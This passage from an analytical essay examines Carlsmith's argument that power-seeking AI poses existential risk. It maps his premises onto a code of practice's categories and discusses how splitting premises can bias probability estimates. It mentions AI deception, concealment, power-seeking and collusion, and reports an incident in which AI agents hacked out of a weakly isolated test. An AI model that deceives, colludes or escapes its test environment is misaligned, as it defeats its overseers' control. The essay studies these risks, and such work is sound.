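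The capabilities include hacking, long-range planning and the ability to recognise a test, which are also capabilities in Carlsmith's argument. Propensities, which include power-seeking, are tendencies to behave in certain ways, so they are close to dispositions. The code lists deception under both headings, as an ability and as a tendency to use that ability harmfully. The same distinction applies to the concealment example.

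The list of propensities also includes unreliable performance and a tendency to make things up. These faults matter to a company checking its product, but Carlsmith would not count them as misalignment unless they came from a problem with the system's objectives.

Affordances and the other sources cover a model's circumstances, such as access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, the security of the infrastructure, and the balance between attack and defence. Many of these are matters of opportunity, which the three-way sorting handles badly. For example, whether a bookkeeper has the keys to the safe is a separate question from how he got them, since the owner may have handed them over or he may have copied them. Sorting by whose choice makes a claim true works if the owner handed them over. If the bookkeeper copied them, it splits the single fact that he has the keys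 between his skill, his dishonesty and the owner's lax security.

The same difficulty arose with High-Impact Failures, where the inputs a system meets had to be classified as a human decision "plus outside events". "Opportunity" would be a better label for that component. It would also suit the balance between attack and defence, which is neither one system's ability nor one person's choice.

The code's list has its own gap, because it leaves out most of the reasons behind people's decisions. It includes the motivation of malicious users, but not the commercial pressure on a company to release a model it suspects is flawed. The release strategy is listed as part of the model's circumstances, alongside its access to tools. This makes sense in a document meant to guide companies, where predicting what they will do matters less. Carlsmith's argument depends on that prediction, and his Incentives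 premise would not fit well in any of the code's three lists.

The code's categories account for much of the Hugging Face break-in, but not for the staff's misjudgment. The agents' hacking skill is a capability. Their teamwork and disregard for the law match two of the code's propensities, "colluding" and "lawlessness", and the weak isolation of the test was an affordance. In June, staff had advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious run. The closest entry for that mistake is the level of human oversight, which would not explain why the people on call misjudged the alert.

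### More components, lower totals

Splitting premises into more components can lower the estimated risk. The five mixed premises have 18 components. Someone who gave each component a 90% probability and multiplied them would get about 15%. At 80% each, which still sounds fairly confident, the result would be less than 2%.

Soares objected to Carlsmith's six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the product of their probabilities will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worried that the format had largely produced the number. His own answers also changed with the format, multiplying to 77% with three premises and about 69% with all six.

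Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Trump's early success was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, which made him more likely to pass the later stages too.

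Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy. His caution seems justified, since the errors Yudkowsky describes are misuses of multiplication that a careful forecaster can avoid.

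#### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith accepts that long arguments are prone to these biases, but he warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he cut his own argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement between the two estimates is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking about the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

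Carlsmith also reversed the argument by listing ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. Soares objected that this introduces the opposite bias. If any one of six ways would be enough, giving each a 50% chance makes survival 98% likely. He suggested instead listing things that must *all* go right, such as having at least 20 years to prepare, alignment being fairly easy, and researchers taking it seriously and handling it competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without one of the three, so the result depends heavily on whether all of them are necessary.

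He replied more generally that the number of steps should match the real structure of the argument. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is rightly split into separate unlikely events. Where one underlying factor makes several premises more likely, he would make that factor a premise too, and he suggested very rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society as candidates.

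An invented example shows how much a shared factor can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and firms will turn out to be careless or competent. If they are careless, High-Impact Failures has a 90% chance and Disempowerment, given such failures, has 70%. If they are competent, the figures are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 26%. But the real chance of both is higher:

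0.5 × 90% × 70% + 0.5 × 40% × 10% = 33.5%

The simple product is too low because a trillion-dollar failure is a sign that people are careless, which should raise the chance of Disempowerment from 40% to about 52%. This does not show that Carlsmith's 40% is wrong, because his figure is already supposed to take the earlier failure into account. A reviewer who forgot to do the same would put the chance about 12 percentage points too low.

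Sorting premises by kind can help reviewers find shared factors. Both human decision premises depend on many of the same governments and firms, so a reviewer who doubts their competence under one premise should normally doubt it under the other. Carlsmith saw less connection between how easy alignment is and how well society responds, which are claims of different kinds. Concealment is an exception because it makes the technical problem harder and the human response worse.

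#### When to multiply

Carlsmith reports that the superforecasters' survey included a question about this bias, which asked whether multiplying their probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the risk directly, and in which direction. This is a good check because it compares two answers from the same person. The gap between the group's stated total and the product of its medians can't substitute for this comparison, because that gap could arise even if nobody were biased.

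The same check works for the components of a single premise. Splitting a premise is useful whenever it helps to identify what a probability rests on, but the components should be multiplied only if they meet three conditions:

1. The premise cannot be true unless every component is true.
2. Each probability assumes that the earlier components are true, and takes account of what their truth would reveal about the world.
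3. The product is close to the probability the same person would give the whole premise directly, or the person can explain the difference and correct one of the two.

If the components fail any of these conditions, it is better to keep a single probability for the premise and ask which component, if false, would change that probability most. Alignment Difficulty fails the first condition because it is a comparison. A reviewer who gives it 40% can still say whether that figure would fall further if ordinary training turned out to produce harmless objectives or if buyers turned out to have begun refusing every doubtful system.
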